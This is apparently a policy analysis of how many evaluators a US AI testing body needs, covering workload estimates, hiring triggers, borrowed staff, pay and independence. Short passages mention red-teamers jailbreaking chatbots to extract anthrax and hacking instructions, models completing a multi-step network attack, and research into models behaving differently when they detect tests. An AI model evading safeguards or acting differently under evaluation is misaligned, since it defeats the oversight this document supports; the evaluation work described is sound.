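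NIST's budget request gives a rough check on the work per model. With the extra posts, CAISSI would aim to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without them, it would publish four in 2027 and five a year from 2029. The 34 extra posts, once filled, would add seven reports a year, or one for every 4.9 person-years. At 200 working days a year, that is about 970 person-days per report.

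This probably overstates the work per model because the new staff would also do research and help with standards, and CAISSI can test a model without publishing a report. If the staff spent half their time on reports, the estimate would be about 490 person-days. The illustrative figure of 400 is therefore reasonable and may be low.

The peak is easier to reduce than the average. Suppose half of the 400 person-days for each model go into building tests, which evaluators can do before the model arrives. Three models arriving in the same window would then need only 600 person-days of work in that window, or about 29 evaluators, close to the average of 24. Early preparation can therefore help in a busy month nearly as much as doubling the staff. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISSI, expects many tests to stay in use for years before they need major changes, which would make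 early preparation worthwhile. The saving disappears if each new model is so much stronger that the old tests no longer distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

Dividing the work between many bodies has the opposite effect. The EU's AI Act gives its central AI Office the supervision of general-purpose models and gives much of the remaining enforcement to authorities in 27 member states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each national authority has enough specialist work for half a person, or about 14 people across all 27. If each employs two specialists so that one can cover for the other, they employ 54 in total. A shared pool would need far fewer, although national authorities would still need people who know local law and speak the language.

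### What AI can and cannot take over

AI already does part of the testing. The New York Times watched a UK AISI team extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. CAISSI's careers page lists manual and automated attacks on AI agents, and infrastructure for running large evaluations quickly.

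Automation will probably go much further. UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually take 20 hours. A model that can carry out such an attack can probably also help build the test network, run the attack in many variations and draft the report.

People may still have to judge the results. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates work into execution, which produces an output, and evaluation, which judges whether the output is correct and fit for use. When AI makes execution cheap, the number of outputs can grow faster than people can check them. Gan expresses the share that gets checked as

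φ = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* ÷ (*κG*)

up to a maximum of 1. Here *m* is the share of checking that a machine can do mechanically, *V* is the human time available, *G* is the number of outputs, and *κ* is the human time each one requires. In Gan's example, machines do 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent gets checked. If the number of outputs doubles, the share falls to 40 percent.

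How well this fits AI testing depends on the test. A computer can check whether a model found a password hidden in a test network, so *m* is close to 1 and people can run thousands of trials. But a specialist may have to judge whether a recipe for a pathogen would work. IFP also points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed an answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

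AI can also do some of that reading, which would raise *m*. A body would then have to verify the AI reader, and take particular care if the reader came from the company whose model it was testing. UK AISI is studying whether models recognise tests and behave differently during them. If they do, testers need to investigate good scores more than they used to.

Gan offers only limited evidence that people fall behind. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But since 2022 reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident. An oversight body that counted only completed tests could similarly miss a decline in how carefully people read the results.

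The workload model can combine the two forces. Suppose AI takes over 240 of the 400 person-days per AI model and needs no supervision for them. The remaining 160 days for each of the 12 models require about ten evaluators, fewer than the lowest figure in the table. Now suppose the number of models doubles and stronger abilities add 100 days of human work to each. The body then needs 24 × 260 ÷ 200, or about 31 evaluators, which is more than it needed at first even though AI does 60 percent of the original work.

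New duties could further increase the number of staff needed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan already gives CAISI 17 tasks, from research on security to analysis of foreign competitors. A draft bill that Transformer describes would also have it license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. These duties would take up evaluators' time without increasing the number of models to be tested, so a planner should estimate the staff for them separately.

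Automation may also affect the supply of evaluators, though much later. In Gan's model, people learn to judge work by doing it, so if companies hire fewer beginners now, there will be fewer experienced evaluators later. Gan cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others after late 2022. Gan found no such effect on young workers in a different dataset, and nobody has tested the prediction about experienced evaluators.

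An oversight body can protect itself by training beginners. NIST's 2027 request appears to include no beginners in technical work, since all 29 technical posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000. Hiring experienced people makes sense for a body that needs results within a year, but it leaves CAISSI dependent on other employers to train its future staff.

### Ranges and yearly revision

A range is more useful than a single figure such as "24 evaluators", which doesn't show what could make the plan wrong, but only if the planner varies the assumptions that matter most. BLS did not do this in its pandemic scenarios for security analysts.

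IFP's budget range for CAISI runs from $26 million a year for a limited version, which could run basic tests, to $84 million for an equipped version, which could carry out all its tasks. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and adds set percentages for other overheads, contracts and computing. By those figures, the limited version would have about 57 staff and the equipped one about 185.

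The two budgets describe different amounts of work that the government could choose to do, but they don't show how either budget would change if companies released twice as many models. A finance ministry needs to see the effect of testing for more risks separately from the effect of more models arriving, because it can decide the first but has to prepare for the second.

Revising the plan every year would catch errors that a fixed plan would miss, but public budgets change slowly. IFP argues that NIST's $27 million request for 2027 understates the urgency because it predates the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5. By June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. What evaluators learned that summer could therefore take more than 15 months to affect the budget, and hiring would come after that.

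### Hiring triggers

A government could shorten this delay by approving money in advance and releasing it when the workload reaches an agreed level. The right level depends on how fast work is growing and how long hiring takes. If work grows by a fraction *g* each year and recruits take *L* years to start, the body should begin hiring when this share of its capacity is in use:

Trigger = 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)ᴸ

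| Growth in work | Recruits start after six months | Recruits start after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 82% | 67% |
| 100% a year | 71% | 50% |

If work doubles every year and hiring takes a year, a body with 24 evaluators should start recruiting more when it has work for only 12. A finance ministry would probably find that hard to accept, since half the staff would seem to have nothing to do. If hiring took six months, the body could wait until it had work for 17. Faster hiring also reduces how many people a body must employ before it needs them.

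The evidence for triggers is indirect. DHS's experience shows how much time an agency can lose after it decides to hire, but does not show that a trigger would have helped. A single busy month could also set off a trigger, so it should use an average over perhaps six months. Because a trigger that only responds to growth can only add staff, it also needs an equivalent rule for cutting them.

Person-days of testing, including unpublished work, would be a better measure of workload than published reports. NIST ties its requested posts to the number of reports CAISSI publishes, which comes close to a trigger. But in June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Some publications have evidently continued, because NIST's news page also lists an item about GLM-5.3, released in August. If a body can test ten models and publish reports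 on two, the number of reports is a poor guide to how many staff it needs.

### Borrowed staff and reserve lists

Borrowed staff suit a short peak because the body pays for them only while it needs them. In the illustrative example, the month with three models requires 33 people beyond the permanent 24, or about 690 extra person-days. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person a year, a person-day costs $1,750, so the borrowed staff would cost about $1.2 million. Training each of them for ten days a year would add $0.6 million. Employing 33 more people permanently would cost $11.6 million a year, although they could also do useful work in quieter months.

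The difficulty is finding 33 qualified people who can leave their jobs at a few weeks' notice. IFP lists temporary assignments and staff on loan from other agencies among the ways to expand CAISSI quickly, but considers these too piecemeal to sustain even the limited version. That is a fair judgement about running a body permanently on borrowed staff, but a reserve that works one or two months a year is easier to sustain, particularly if its members already work for agencies that test weapons or defend networks.

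A reserve list of assessed candidates removes only part of the delay. DHS had one and still filled posts slowly. The lists would work better if candidates completed vetting before a vacancy arose. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that clearance takes a long time and can prevent experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. CAISSI employs only American citizens. Both bodies could use more people if they separated the work that requires secrecy from the rest.

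CAISI has tried several ways to recruit experts besides ordinary hiring. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers. One team also takes research associates, but it accepts applications only in February and August, so if it needed more people for a model that arrived in April, it would have to wait until August for new applicants.

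### Outside evaluators

Private evaluators can add capacity faster than a government can create posts. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST also relies on such help in its 2027 request, which includes about $5.1 million for research contracts and other outside services, as much as for the new staff's pay and benefits.

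IFP thinks that people outside government can do much of the research on tests, and that companies are already very good at measuring general abilities. But it wants CAISSI to repeat and review some of those measurements so that the government doesn't depend on developers' own figures. Outside work therefore changes what public staff do more than it removes the need for them. Suppose reviewing an outside test takes a quarter as long as running it. If outsiders do half of the 4,800 person-days of testing in the example, public staff still have 2,400 days of testing and 600 days of review, which would take 15 people instead of 24.

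Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who employs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that claims about the safety of AI systems still rely on tests by the developers or by firms the developers select. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. This would make them more independent, but someone competent would have to decide which ones to accredit, and outside firms would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the government.

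### Broad skills

NIST's request covers 34 posts with 13 job titles. Only five are for "AI evaluations scientists" and two for data scientists. The others include specialists in cyber attacks, physical scientists, IT specialists and a standards architect. UK AISI similarly recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. A forecast for any single occupation would have left out most of these people.

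Hiring people with broad skills also protects a body from errors in forecasting the mix of work. Suppose it has 12 cyber evaluators and 12 biology evaluators, but one year there is enough work for 16 in cyber and eight in biology. If everyone works only in their own field, the body has four too few people in cyber and four too many in biology. If four of the biology evaluators can also run cyber tests, it has enough people for both even though the forecast was wrong.

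A software engineer cannot learn to judge a pathogen recipe in a few weeks. A testing body could sensibly employ people who can design, run and check many kinds of tests, and share the rarest specialists with other agencies. IFP expects a similar arrangement for chemical, biological and nuclear tests, which it thinks CAISSI would develop with the energy and homeland security departments.

### Pay and independence

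Governments cannot match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to work there. Some call it a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not plan to stay. As with the US Tech Force, short stays mean constant recruitment. A body of 100 people must replace 50 a year if staff stay for two years, but 25 if they stay for four. Better promotion prospects might keep staff longer, and so help as much as a recruitment campaign. GovInsider lists rigid promotion structures among the frustrations of working for the British government.

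Experienced recruits often come from the companies whose models they will test, so they may have friends, shares or hopes of a future job there. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company's value may have risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $900 billion. A strict rule on shares makes a body more independent but reduces the number of candidates, because few people would give up so much.

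A milder rule would bar staff from testing their former employers' models, and a planner can calculate how much this would slow testing. If eight of the 24 evaluators in the example came from one company, only 16 could test its models. Testing three models that arrived from that company in the same month would then take 75 working days instead of 50. Employees on loan from AI companies would have a much sharper conflict of interest, because they would expect to return. Universities and other agencies are better sources for the reserve.

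Oversight staff also need independence from politicians, which hiring more people does not provide. Transformer reports that the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher from the leadership of CAISSI after four days, partly because of its hostility to the company. According to the Associated Press, critics fear that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or suppress the centre's findings, although others think it could bring more influence and money. A larger staff would improve the advice that officials receive, but neither the government nor the companies have to act on what CAISSI finds.

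### Slow hiring in the 2027 plan

NIST counts its 34 new posts as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumes that a quarter of the working time will be lost while posts are empty. That is the same as everyone starting after three months. If they started after six months on average, CAISSI would gain 17 full-time equivalents that year. If everyone took 13 months, as one DHS recruit did, it would gain none that year.

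The assumption of three months looks optimistic for people who may need security clearance, especially since no team was hiring when the fiscal year began. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that the centre could benefit from more resources, as FedScoop reported. More money would allow evaluators to start work in 2027 only if NIST also hired them faster than other agencies have hired technical staff.

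### Too many staff or too few

The cost of surplus evaluators is fairly easy to estimate. At $350,000 each, 24 would cost $8.4 million a year and 72 would cost $25.2 million. These sums are small for a national government but large compared with CAISSI's budget. IFP compares its $84 million proposal with the price of one fighter jet, which shows that the government could afford it but not that it is the best use of the money. As with ISC2's workforce gap, the people who want more staff don't have to decide what to cut to pay for them.

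The consequences of having too few evaluators are much less certain. A shortage could delay a release, rush a test or leave a dangerous ability unnoticed. IFP describes the American response to Mythos as hurried, with the White House setting up a task force within days and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still lacking access to the model weeks later. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Transformer adds that in documents accompanying later models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had. UK AISI's larger staff probably helped, but the institute also had more money and steadier leadership, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of headcount.

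The table below uses the invented workload figures to show how the plan should depend on the balance between the harm from too few evaluators and the waste from too many. It assumes that the six average requirements in the earlier table (12, 24, 24, 36, 48 and 72 evaluators) are equally likely and that each surplus evaluator wastes $350,000 a year. It gives the average yearly loss under two assumptions about the harm each missing evaluator causes.

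| Evaluators employed | Loss if a missing evaluator costs $350,000 | Loss if a missing evaluator costs $1.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $5.6 million | $20.3 million |
| 36 | $5.6 million | $14.0 million |
| 48 | $7.0 million | $11.2 million |
| 72 | $12.6 million | $12.6 million |

If a missing evaluator costs as much as a surplus one, the body should employ between 24 and 36 people. If a missing evaluator costs four times as much, it should employ 48, even though that is more than it needs in four of the six cases. If surplus staff can also do work worth half their cost, such as building the next year's tests, 72 becomes the best of the four choices.

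These calculations cover only the average workload, so a body would still need reserve staff for busy months. They also assume it can find 72 good evaluators. If the last 20 it hires are much less capable than the first 50, or come from other public bodies that need them just as much, the case for the larger staff is weaker than it looks in the table.
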